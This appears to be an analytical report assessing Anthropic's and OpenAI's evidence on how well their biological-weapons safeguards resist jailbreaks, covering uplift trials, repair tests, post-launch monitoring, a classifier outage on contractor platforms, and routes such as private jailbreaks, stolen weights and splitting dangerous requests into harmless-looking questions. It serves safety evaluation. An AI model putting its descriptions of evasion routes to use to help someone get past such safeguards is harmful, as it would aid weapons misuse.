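The novices in the trial used a jailbreak that someone else had made, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. They didn't need any skill at breaking safeguards, because the tool did it for them. But they may have got less out of the jailbreak than its inventor could, since an expert can adjust a prompt when the answer is vague.

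Anthropic also gave the jailbreak group three days, while the other groups had two, because technical problems with the models and the tool delayed that group at the start. Anthropic checked that the tool drew out relevant answers, and it helped anyone who reported errors. If the extra day more than made up for the delay, the jailbreak group had an advantage, which would make its low score more convincing.

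The result covers one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that it applies to all of them. Anthropic describes the jailbreak as recently discovered but doesn't explain why it chose this one. The result would be reassuring about other jailbreaks too if this was the strongest then known, but if it was simply the latest, a better one may already have existed. UK AISI found that its universal jailbreaks get answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's, which suggests that some jailbreaks would have done much better in this trial.

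### What eight people per group can detect

Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of the difference between two groups, is the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The table gives the chance that a trial finds a statistically significant difference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| True difference (*d*) | 8 people per group | 45 people per group |
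|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 80% | Over 99% |

With eight people per group, Anthropic could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, large enough that the average member of the better group would outscore about 93% of the other group. Even if the jailbreak had given participants a benefit usually classed as large, Anthropic would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing it.

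For Anthropic's result to reach significance with so few people, the helpful-only group must have beaten each of the others by at least about 1.1 standard deviations. This is good evidence that an unguarded model helps novices write better plans. The finding of no difference between the jailbreak and internet groups is much weaker, because even if their averages were identical, the 95% interval for the true difference would run from about −1.1 to +1.1 standard deviations.

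Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 without safeguards to help decide whether the model needed ASL-3 protection. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI developers, reports that groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft an acquisition plan, which the consultancy Deloitte graded. According to *Primers • Claude 4*, a secondary summary of the model's system card, the internet group averaged 25% ± 13% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%.

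The unguarded model added 38 points. If the ±13 points are standard deviations, 1.1 of them is about 14 points. Even if a trial of eight people per group found no difference, it could not rule out that a jailbreak preserved 14 of the 38 points, or more than a third of the model's help. If the ±13 points are 95% intervals, individual scores vary more, and the share rises to about half. This estimate is rough because it uses numbers from one trial to interpret another. Anthropic could replace it with an exact calculation by publishing the three averages and their spread.

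### Rubric scores in the public demo

Anthropic also cites its February 2025 demo as evidence that jailbreaks weaken answers. For each of the eight chemical-weapons questions, it compared the average rubric score of the jailbroken answers that passed with that of answers from a helpful-only model.

| Question | Pass mark | Jailbroken answers that passed | Helpful-only answers | Jailbroken as a share of helpful-only |
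|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 69% |

On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers contained between 59% and 75% of the details that a helpful-only model gave. Anthropic acknowledges that much of the gap is probably due to contestants stopping at the pass mark, and the scores closely fit this explanation. The average was within 0.2 points of the pass mark on six questions and exactly at the mark on the eighth, so nearly every passing answer barely passed. The scores therefore mainly reflect where Anthropic set the pass mark. If it had required seven details where it required five, the successful contestants would have had to score at least seven.

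The sixth question is more informative. Contestants scored two points above the pass mark on average, perhaps because a strategy that worked produced a nearly complete answer, and still fell 3.6 points short of the helpful-only model. This is some evidence of real degradation, but it comes from a single question.

The comparison is also biased in the opposite direction, because the jailbroken average leaves out every failed answer while the helpful-only average apparently includes weak ones. This probably explains why, on the second question, the jailbroken answers seem to do better than the helpful-only model, which averaged barely above the pass mark. Anthropic could have removed this bias by dropping the helpful-only answers that fell below the pass mark, although that would not correct for contestants stopping early.

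Counting details also gives each one equal weight. An answer with 65% of the details might be nearly as useful as the full one, or useless if it lacks the one the rest depend on. The 24-person trial is better evidence of how useful the answers are, because its participants had to turn them into a plan.

### OpenAI's quiz

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent with more people but a much shorter task. It piloted the method with experienced red-teamers who had no background in biosafety, then used a vendor to recruit contractors with degrees or experience in sciences other than biology. Participants spent at least a day getting used to the product. Each then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources, and one with a pre-launch version of ChatGPT agent. Each quiz had 10 to 15 questions about producing one of two biological agents, and graders gave partial credit for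 specific and complete answers.

The table gives OpenAI's average scores with their 95% intervals. The last two columns are calculated from those figures, treating the two conditions as independent groups.

| Topic | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Difference in points (95% interval) | *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 (−3 to +15) | 0.26 (−0.2 to 0.7) |
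| Second | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 (−13 to +11) | −0.03 (−0.5 to 0.4) |

Treating the conditions as independent seems reasonable. The group sizes suggest that 48 people took the first topic with the agent and the second without it, while 38 others did the reverse and five of them didn't finish. If so, each row compares different people.

It also appears that everyone used the agent in the second quiz. Practice could therefore have raised the scores with the agent, or tiredness could have lowered them, and with this design there is no way to separate either from the effect of the model. OpenAI could have avoided this by letting half the participants use the agent first.

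### How large an effect the quiz leaves open

OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of *d* = 0.6, which it calls large. That effect equals about 13 points on the first topic and 16 on the second. OpenAI then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and got *p* = 0.95 for the first topic and 0.99 for the second.

A *p*-value shows how often data at least this favorable to a claim would turn up if the claim were false, so values near 1 give no support to an effect above 0.6. Reversing the test, to ask whether the effect is *less* than 0.6, turns 0.95 into 0.05 and 0.99 into 0.01, so the evidence against a large effect is borderline on the first topic and fairly strong on the second. A non-significant result alone would not show that the effect is below 0.6, because a very small study would almost always produce one.

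OpenAI fairly concludes that the agent did not have a large effect in this setting, but a moderate effect remains possible. For example, a true gain of nine points on the first topic would be a *d* of about 0.4, well inside the interval. If the effect was the same on both topics, pooling them gives a *d* of about 0.1, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.4, which makes even a moderate effect somewhat unlikely. But the effect may well differ between topics, and an attacker needs help with only one of them.

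The averages may also hide a difference in spread. The standard deviation on the first topic, calculated from the intervals, was about 13 points without the agent and 27 with it. If scores followed a bell curve, about 1% of people without the agent would score above 75%, compared with 18% with it. A model that helps a few novices a great deal and most not at all would produce this pattern, and those few matter most for the threat model.

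However, this may be because the 38 people who took the first topic without the agent happened to have unusually similar scores. On the second topic, the standard deviation was about 25 points without the agent and 27 with it, so that group was the exception. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of participants in each group who scored above some high mark.

The lack of a helpful-only group is a more basic problem. OpenAI cites the quiz result as reassurance that novices can't readily get dangerous help from the product, and again when it dismisses the risk of piecemeal questioning. The scores support the first claim for an hour's use by people without a jailbreak, but they don't show how much the safeguards contributed. If novices with an unguarded agent would also have scored about 50% on the first topic, the safeguards made no difference to that score.

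Seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They saw substantial potential for it to help users, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgment, and that errors in the details the model gave could set even semi-experienced people back by months. The novices' inexperience, as well as the safeguards, may therefore have contributed to their low scores.

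An hour is also very short compared with the weeks or months in OpenAI's threat model. Anthropic's participants had 16 hours, which is closer, and a jailbreak. OpenAI's trial had enough people to rule out a fairly large effect but simulated an easy version of the threat, while Anthropic's simulated a harder version with too few people. Combining the larger sample with the harder test would require three groups of about 45 people, which is well within the means of either company.

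### From written answers to laboratory work

A plan that scores well may still fail in the lab. Two studies from February 2026 are relevant to this, and their results support different conclusions.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several leading models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On one long virology task, where every participant received the key scientific paper at the start, people with models did no better than people without them. The researchers suspect that much of the models' advantage would have been in finding that paper, so providing it removed that advantage.

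Those participants used models with their usual safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of them had little difficulty obtaining dual-use information. That wording overstates the result. Language models read the participants' written comments, and 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards, which would include anyone who asked only questions that a model was supposed to answer. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study, and most of the other models predate the safeguards introduced with the 2025 launches. The figure is therefore poor evidence about those safeguards, though the gain in accuracy is good evidence that models help novices with written problems.

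The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. From June to August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that used harmless materials and together resembled the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks.

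| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Prediction by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Both the researchers and the forecasters expected the models to more than double the completion rate, but no such effect appeared. This should lower confidence in expert judgments about which kinds of written help matter in practice, including the judgments on which grading rubrics are based.

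The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial does not test safeguards. Switching them off would not remove the models' refusal training, but refusals were probably rare because the tasks were harmless. The trial therefore compares *C* with something close to *H* in the earlier formula. If the difference between them is small in a laboratory, safeguards have little practical help to remove, and a successful jailbreak does less damage than the scores for written plans suggest.

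Some details explain why good written help might not produce results. In the hardest task, people with models requested materials sooner than the others but requested the correct ones at a similar rate, because the models often got them wrong. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because video teaches hand skills better than text does. People who used the models more did not do better in the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

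But the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. More of that group also succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

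With so few completions, the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Their result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase. It is stronger evidence against the large gains that forecasters expected than against a modest gain.

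The laboratory result also isn't a direct reason to discount Anthropic's scores, because Anthropic's participants planned how to acquire a virus, while Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and a working laboratory. A model could be of little use in the laboratory and still help someone with planning and procurement. Participants in the laboratory trial also did not write plans for grading, so the trial can't show whether people with better plans do better laboratory work. To test that, researchers would need to score people's plans and then have the same people carry out a harmless version.

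## Monitoring, repair and bans after launch

Both companies expected people to keep finding jailbreaks after launch. Anthropic's policy requires it to find and fix any breach quickly enough that attackers gain no meaningful advantage, and OpenAI justified releasing ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 partly by its ability to respond to jailbreaks that become public. The harm a jailbreak can do depends on how long the developer takes to notice and fix it. The 2025 figures mostly concern fixing, but events that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 suggest that noticing can take much longer.

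### Anthropic's repair test

A developer that learns of a jailbreak could block that exact prompt, but an attacker might get around the block by changing a few words. Anthropic's method is to have language models write many variations on the reported jailbreak and then to train the classifier on all of them. To see how well this works, Anthropic used about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty:

1. It split the prompts into two halves by date.
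2. It generated variations on the attacks in the earlier half.
3. It trained a classifier on those variations.
4. It measured how many attacks from the later half succeeded.

The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, a factor of about 20. That half had about 8,000 prompts, so successes fell from roughly 880 to 42. Anthropic does not state which system produced the 11%, but it probably already had a classifier, because Anthropic also reports that false alarms rose from a starting level of 17.9%. Without a classifier in the starting system, the test would mainly show that classifiers work, which other tests had already shown.

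The repair caused that rise, to 21.5% on a set of graduate-level biology questions. Anthropic attributes it to the classifier blocking more general biology, and thinks that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology could largely prevent it. Preventing it matters because developers have to repair their safeguards repeatedly, and ten rounds that each added 3.6 points would leave the classifier blocking more than half of such questions. This round covered half a campaign's worth of attacks, though, so fixing a single jailbreak should cause a smaller rise.

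Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours. Putting it into production can add days.

### Why a split by date is an easy test

Splitting by date is better than splitting at random because a random split would put near-identical prompts from the same afternoon on both sides. Splitting by date also matches the order in which a developer encounters attacks.

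However, all of the prompts came from one two-month campaign. The same people were attacking the same prototype with the same ten questions, so many of the later attacks were probably refinements of earlier ones, which the generated variations are designed to cover. The result is good evidence that retraining stops later versions of known tricks, but much weaker evidence that it stops tricks nobody had tried. The later attackers also had no chance to adapt to the retrained classifier.

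Anthropic could have made the test harder by splitting the data by participant, so that nobody's attacks appeared in both the training and test sets. Its researchers did something similar for their 2026 classifiers, testing them on people whose work they had never used in training. Splitting by technique would be harder still, because the classifier would be tested on a whole family of attacks left out of its training data.

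Anthropic cites a result from Sharma and colleagues in which defending against one category of jailbreak also helped against categories the classifier had not seen. This is one reason it expects its safeguards to become more robust as repairs accumulate. But it warns that some attacks will get around these defenses entirely and require a different kind of protection. The jailbreak that government testers found, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards in 2025, seems to have been one of these, and thirty minutes of retraining would not have fixed it.

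### From hours to days

Anthropic's stated repair times are much longer than the test's few hours. It says it can often fix a vulnerability by adjusting its classifiers in 1 to 10 days, but may need weeks to months to address attacks that expose a fundamental weakness. Its response depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how good the resulting answers are, how many questions it works on, what the fix costs and how much the fix would disrupt legitimate users. Anthropic also gave itself at most 30 days to investigate and correct any change that could materially weaken its overall safety argument.

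These are estimates and commitments. Anthropic did not publish a list of past vulnerabilities with the dates it learned of and fixed each one, so readers can't tell what frequency "often" refers to.

OpenAI describes a similar process without giving any times. Its rapid-remediation team gets reports from social media, the bug bounty and its own searches of user traffic. The team may reproduce the jailbreak, confirm that the safeguards missed it, patch the automated systems, update the policy and the safety tests, and decide whether the model needs retraining.

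OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) gives only one repair time, the one business day it took to fix flaws that let an attacker take over an agent's session. Those were partly ordinary software faults, which a programmer can correct directly, so the figure is little guide to how long it takes to fix jailbreaks of the biological safeguards. UK AISI filed a dozen or more reports on those safeguards, and OpenAI describes the kinds of fixes it made in response but not how long they took. It also gives no date for the repair of the jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards around GPT-5 and was still unfixed on launch day.

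### One day in 5 to 10

In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that, allowing for both attacks and repairs, highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available on at most one day in every 5 to 10. A jailbreak counts as publicly known if a person can readily find it by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak".

Anthropic supports its forecast by saying that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that few people have an incentive to look for them, because the guards cover only a narrow range of topics. It also expects to notice public jailbreaks and fix them quickly. But the forecast of 10% to 20% of days is a judgement. Anthropic shows no calculation behind the range, and nobody had measured any of the quantities it depends on in real use.

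Some arithmetic shows what it would take for the forecast to be right. If *N* public jailbreaks appear each year, each stays available for *D* days, and they don't overlap, then

share of days with a jailbreak available = *N* × *D* / 365

The table shows how many jailbreaks a year would use up the allowance.

| Days each jailbreak stays available | Number a year that fills one day in 10 | Number a year that fills one day in 5 |
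|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 73 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

At the fast end of Anthropic's stated repair times, the forecast could still hold with a new public jailbreak every week or two. If repairs take two months, a single repair would take up 16% of the year. The forecast therefore depends far more on the slow repairs, which need a new kind of defense, than on whether retraining takes 30 minutes or three hours.

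It is also unclear how much protection nine days in ten would give. An attacker with a 90-day project would have access on 9 to 18 days. That would badly hinder someone who needs advice every few days as problems come up, which is how Anthropic thinks novices would use the model. It would hardly affect someone who could save up several dozen questions and ask them all in one day.

Protection can lapse without a jailbreak if the classifiers stop working. Anthropic treats an outage in which the model answers harmful questions instead of returning an error as somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, only worse. It expected such outages to be rare but gave no figure. OpenAI lists "system reliability" above 99.9% for both its topical classifier and its reasoning monitor but doesn't define the term. If it means the share of time that each one is running, each could be down for almost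 nine hours a year. OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT would stop answering biology questions during an outage or continue without the failed safeguard.

### Bans and blocks in OpenAI's tests

Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. The process put every red-teamer active on those days in the queue for high-risk accounts, and human reviewers then banned them all.

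The perfect score shows that the process works from end to end, but red-teamers' accounts should be easy to spot because they spend their sessions asking for forbidden material. A careful attacker might mix a few dangerous questions into weeks of ordinary ones. OpenAI doesn't report how many red-team accounts there were. If they belonged to the 16 biologists who tested ChatGPT agent, the process could still miss up to 17% of similar accounts despite a perfect score.

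The test would have been more informative if it had also measured the time between an account's first dangerous request and its ban, since the attacker keeps every answer received before then. It should also have measured how many legitimate biologists the same process would put in the queue, because a process that flagged everyone who asked about viruses would also have caught all of the red-teamers.

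The second figure comes from the GPT-5 contest, where OpenAI reported about one block every four messages. If each message had an independent one-in-four chance of being blocked, a person would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending 24 messages without a block. Someone searching for a jailbreak would therefore leave obvious evidence of the attempt, as UK AISI also concluded.

But the average comes mostly from people whose attacks were failing. The people OpenAI most needs to catch are those with a working jailbreak, and they get fewer blocks almost by definition. OpenAI could have reported how often it blocked participants after they found a working jailbreak. It also doesn't disclose how many blocks lead to a human review. An attacker may also spread the messages over several accounts.

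Enforcement has another gap in the API, where some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not retain the model's answers. OpenAI still screens those answers for dangerous biology and can act on what it detects at the time. But when it later learns of a new jailbreak, it presumably can't search those customers' past answers to see who had already used it.

Both of OpenAI's enforcement figures come from tests. Neither its GPT-5 system card nor its September 2025 account gives the number of accounts the company had banned in ordinary use for seeking help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* describes selected cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, so readers can't use it to estimate what share of abusers the company catches.

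### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic returned to its forecast in a February 2026 Risk Report, nine months after launching Claude Opus 4. It knew of no public universal jailbreak for its guards since May 2025, and the contractors who watch criminal forums for it had not found one in private spaces either. Under the forecast, a jailbreak could have been public on roughly 27 to 54 days over those nine months.

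The contractors found no public jailbreaks, which is fairly good evidence that there were none. Public jailbreaks are by definition those that a simple search turns up, so contractors looking for one would probably have found it. That they found no private jailbreaks is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic concedes that they may have failed to get into the places where people trade them.

By February 2026 Anthropic had also "de-emphasized" offline monitoring, the safeguard best suited to detecting private jailbreaks, because the results were not actionable enough to make it a priority. In 2025 it had planned to run the monitoring classifiers on bounty traffic as well, to learn how reliably they identify people who have got past the guards. It published no estimate of how often people discover jailbreaks. With less of this monitoring, Anthropic depends more on people reporting jailbreaks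 or posting them where its contractors can see them, which a careful attacker would not do.

Bounty participants, who averaged more than 100 active a month, and outside red-teamers found jailbreaks. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, but acknowledged that the repairs took longer than it had hoped. It does not say how many jailbreaks there were or how many days the repairs took, and it redacted parts of this discussion for public safety. The closest figure to a count is the 21 high-risk vulnerabilities from the four contests that Cunningham and colleagues describe, but contest results don't show how long a weakness remained in the product.

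The slow repairs matter because the forecast assumed quick ones. The forecast held up because no jailbreak became public, and repair speed was never tested. If someone had posted a privately found jailbreak on the day Anthropic learned of it, people could have used it until the repair was finished. Anthropic would presumably have repaired it faster than a private one, since it takes public availability into account and says it would consider costly measures if jailbreaks were available too often. The private repair times are therefore probably an upper estimate for public jailbreaks, but without the numbers nobody outside the company can tell whether that estimate is two weeks or four months.

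Anthropic promised to revisit repair times in its next Risk Report, which came out in August 2026. The Next Web's article on that report, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), mentions no repair times for jailbreaks. Outside reviews have not supplied them either. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed only the February report's section on automated research and development. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the reports but, according to The Next Web, had not done so by August.

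The February report gives some firm numbers on exemptions from the guards. One large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000, and a few hundred other users had one each. These numbers exclude a government version of Claude for people with security clearances.

### Eleven months without classifiers

In February, Anthropic also described regular tests in which it sends identical prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds that host its models, to check that the guards block the same content on each. The tests covered the platforms where customers use Claude, but not those where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers to produce training data.

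The Next Web reports that Anthropic first deployed its blocking classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on any traffic through those platforms until April 2026. An internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so any flagged conversation left no record for reviewers. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

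Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything that people had written on the platforms in that period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But staff read only the conversations that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the finding depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognizes dangerous ones. A miss rate, measured on planted examples, would show how reliable the search is.

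The classifiers were off for eleven months for people on those platforms, which is relevant to the expectation that classifier outages would be rare. The gap doesn't contradict the forecast as Anthropic worded it, because the platforms weren't open to the public and no jailbreak was involved. Anthropic published its February assessment during the gap and has since changed its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

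In a second, shorter incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models they were not supposed to use. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them Mythos Preview ran without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

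The response was far faster than the 1 to 10 days Anthropic had given for adjusting its classifiers, but it made little difference to the total exposure because nearly all of it came before the tip. The 2025 figures include no estimate of how long a failure goes unnoticed. After finding the contractor-platform gap, Anthropic concluded that it was more likely to have other, similar problems it didn't know about.

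## Routes to misuse that no published figure covers

Anthropic's safeguards report describes seven ways in which an attacker could get sustained help from Claude. The forecast of one day in 5 to 10 applies only to the first, a public universal jailbreak. For each of the other six, Anthropic briefly argues that the route is unlikely but doesn't estimate how unlikely. OpenAI takes a similar approach to the remaining risks it lists for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Some of these arguments are fairly convincing, but others conflict with the companies' later disclosures or with evidence elsewhere in the same documents.

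### Private jailbreaks

An attacker could discover a universal jailbreak and keep it secret, or get one from someone else, perhaps on a black market. Anthropic argues that this would help only if the attacker had the jailbreak well before bounty participants, other red-teamers or people who post jailbreaks online found it, because Anthropic starts fixing weaknesses once it knows about them.

The attacker is therefore racing other searchers, who have to find the same jailbreak or one similar enough for a single repair to stop both. If the bounty's roughly 100 active participants each spent four hours a week on it and found universal jailbreaks at the public demo's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would find one about every nine weeks. If only one jailbreak exists, the attacker can expect to keep it for about nine weeks. If five exist and all are equally hard to find, the average wait before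 the participants find the attacker's rises to 46 weeks, which is long enough for the kind of project both companies worry about. Retraining against one attack also helps against others, so the true wait is probably between these two figures.

The main protection is therefore how hard it is to find a jailbreak at all. At the demo's rate, one person of average skill working full-time would need nearly two years to find one, though the most skilled contestants needed about a week.

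Anthropic lists several conditions for misuse through a purchased jailbreak. The seller must find the jailbreak early and sell it only to people who won't reveal it, and the attacker must be one of those few buyers and accept the risk of getting caught making the purchase. Anthropic considers this combination unlikely, but the conditions are not independent. A patch would make the jailbreak worthless, so any seller has a strong reason to choose a few discreet buyers. Anthropic's contractors look for such sales but may not reach the places where they happen. Anthropic could measure the recall of this monitoring by planting decoy offers and counting how many the contractors report.

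### Exempted customers and contractors

An attacker could also pose as a legitimate customer to get an exemption from the classifier guards, or steal an exempted customer's access key. Anthropic relies on vetting, security requirements, monitoring of exempted customers and searches for leaked keys. These measures are sensible, but the risk also depends on how many users are exempt. By February 2026, one life-sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users. The table shows how small individual risks add up across that many people, using invented probabilities and assuming that each user's risk is independent.

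| Yearly chance that one user's access falls into the wrong hands | Chance of at least one case among 10,000 users |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |

Few people who steal keys would want help with biology, so the chance of a weapon attempt is lower than these chances. Still, the figures show that vetting and key security must be extremely good for each user to keep the total risk small.

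An attacker with a stolen account would gain less under OpenAI's planned exemption, which keeps weaponization requests blocked. OpenAI calls the risk minimal because of its strict access conditions and vetting, but it had not finished the program at either launch, so it had no record of how well the vetting worked.

The largest known lapse in Anthropic's safeguards involved contractors, who were not on its list of threats. For eleven months, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later admitted an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Even if Anthropic is right about all six of its less likely variants, it may have missed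 others.

### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer's classifiers, monitoring and bans have no effect. Anthropic says its security controls make stealing the weights very difficult for the vast majority of attackers.

On May 14, 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security has to resist. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic describes the revision as minor. The change probably has little effect on whether a novice could steal the weights, but it matters more in another scenario Anthropic describes, in which a capable thief removes the safeguards and lets other people use the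 model.

Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the thief would have to make the model generally available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. That argument is good for a public website offering the stolen model, but weaker if people have already copied the files or the thief shares them with only a few others. The cost of the hardware needed to run such a large model would presumably stop many novices, although Anthropic does not make this argument.

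Zach Stein-Perlman, who analyzes AI companies' safety claims, regards stolen weights as a greater danger than misuse through the API. OpenAI names the kinds of security it uses but gives few details. In *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog ailabwatch a week after ChatGPT agent launched, Stein-Perlman wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI was claiming to meet its own High standard for security, and that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim.

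### Short exchanges

Both companies assume that an attacker needs help over weeks or months. Anthropic's main analysis excludes the novice who gets a usable plan in one session, because the company thinks someone with months to spend is far more likely to benefit from continuing advice. It says it cannot be confident about how likely the shorter route is.

A short exchange could be enough even though continuing advice is better. In Anthropic's own trial, novices with an unguarded model wrote significantly better plans in at most 16 hours than novices with only the internet. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that good written help often fails to produce results in the lab, where problems keep coming up. That trial supports Anthropic's assumption more for laboratory work than for planning.

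More capable models may also need fewer exchanges to give the same help. Two virologists from SecureBio spent about ten hours testing ChatGPT agent and, according to OpenAI, found they could combine tasks more effectively than with earlier models. The agent could handle background, experimental design and practical help in a single interaction. A threat model that assumes dozens of queries may therefore become outdated even if attackers need as much help as before.

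Someone who needs only one good answer doesn't need a universal jailbreak, so the share of individual attacks that succeed matters more than it does for a long project. OpenAI's 19 API testers also looked for useful help that an attacker could get quickly, and produced three actionable reports in about 380 hours. But neither company measured how much of a complete plan a user could get in one session.

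### Weapons outside the classifiers' scope

Anthropic says it focused on some approaches to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that its protection against others is weaker. It considers the others less likely and does not interpret its policy as requiring strong assurance against them. Anthropic developed its threat models with Deloitte, SecureBio and an expert workshop organized by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It understandably keeps the details internal, so outsiders cannot check whether the other approaches are less likely.

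The published robustness figures don't fill this gap. Anthropic's public demo used questions about chemical weapons, but it tested classifiers that Anthropic never deployed. Anthropic's automated robustness test of the safeguards it was about to launch used questions about biology, the only field those safeguards covered.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in both biology and chemistry, but the first stage of its monitoring checks only whether content is related to biology. OpenAI gives priority to biological evaluations because biological threats could be more severe. That is a good reason to protect biology first, but none of the published recall figures measure how well the system handles chemical weapons. UK AISI's experts needed far less time to break one model on other harmful topics than on biology, so protection in one area may not extend to another.

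### Harmless-looking questions that add up

An attacker could ask several innocent-looking questions in different sessions and combine the answers into information that the safeguards would block in a single answer. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it designed its classifiers to block attempts to get harmful help through benign questions.

Anthropic describes what the classifiers are meant to do but gives no result showing that they succeed. The classifiers also can't block every question that could help with misuse, because students and biologists ask many of the same ones. Anthropic deliberately let through about a third of the questions in WMDP. A safeguard that checks only one conversation has no access to what the user asked in another. Offline monitoring could look for patterns across sessions, but Anthropic had cut back on it by February 2026.

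OpenAI calls the risk low, "as demonstrated by" its study in which novices gained no significant uplift from ChatGPT agent. Even for novices, the study is weak support for this claim, because participants had an hour to answer a set list of questions. It didn't test what someone could assemble over many sessions.

Novices' low scores are almost no guide to what a trained biologist could achieve. Splitting a dangerous request into harmless parts takes expertise, because the person has to know which parts matter and how they fit together, and novices are the least able to do this.

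OpenAI's threat model names experts as a second pathway to misuse, so OpenAI can't disregard skilled users. Specialists who tried ChatGPT agent without safeguards expected it to help people with laboratory experience most, and thought it could cut days of research to minutes. They weren't judging the agent with safeguards, but their views show why a result from novices may not apply to everyone else.

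OpenAI could make a better argument, which is that it trains its models to withhold actionable detail on dual-use topics from all ordinary users, so the pieces a user can collect should be general, and an expert probably knows most of them already. This may well be correct, and OpenAI could test it by giving trained biologists only answers that pass the safeguards and comparing what they assemble with what similar biologists assemble from the internet. It already has some relevant data, because its red-teamers could submit several conversations together, but it has not said how many of the 16 submissions above its risk threshold depended on combining conversations.

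OpenAI used the same argument for GPT-5, although the novices had tested ChatGPT agent. The change of model matters because GPT-5's safe completions give general answers to some questions that an older model would have refused. This probably makes each answer safer and the model more useful, but it also gives a patient user more pieces of information to collect.

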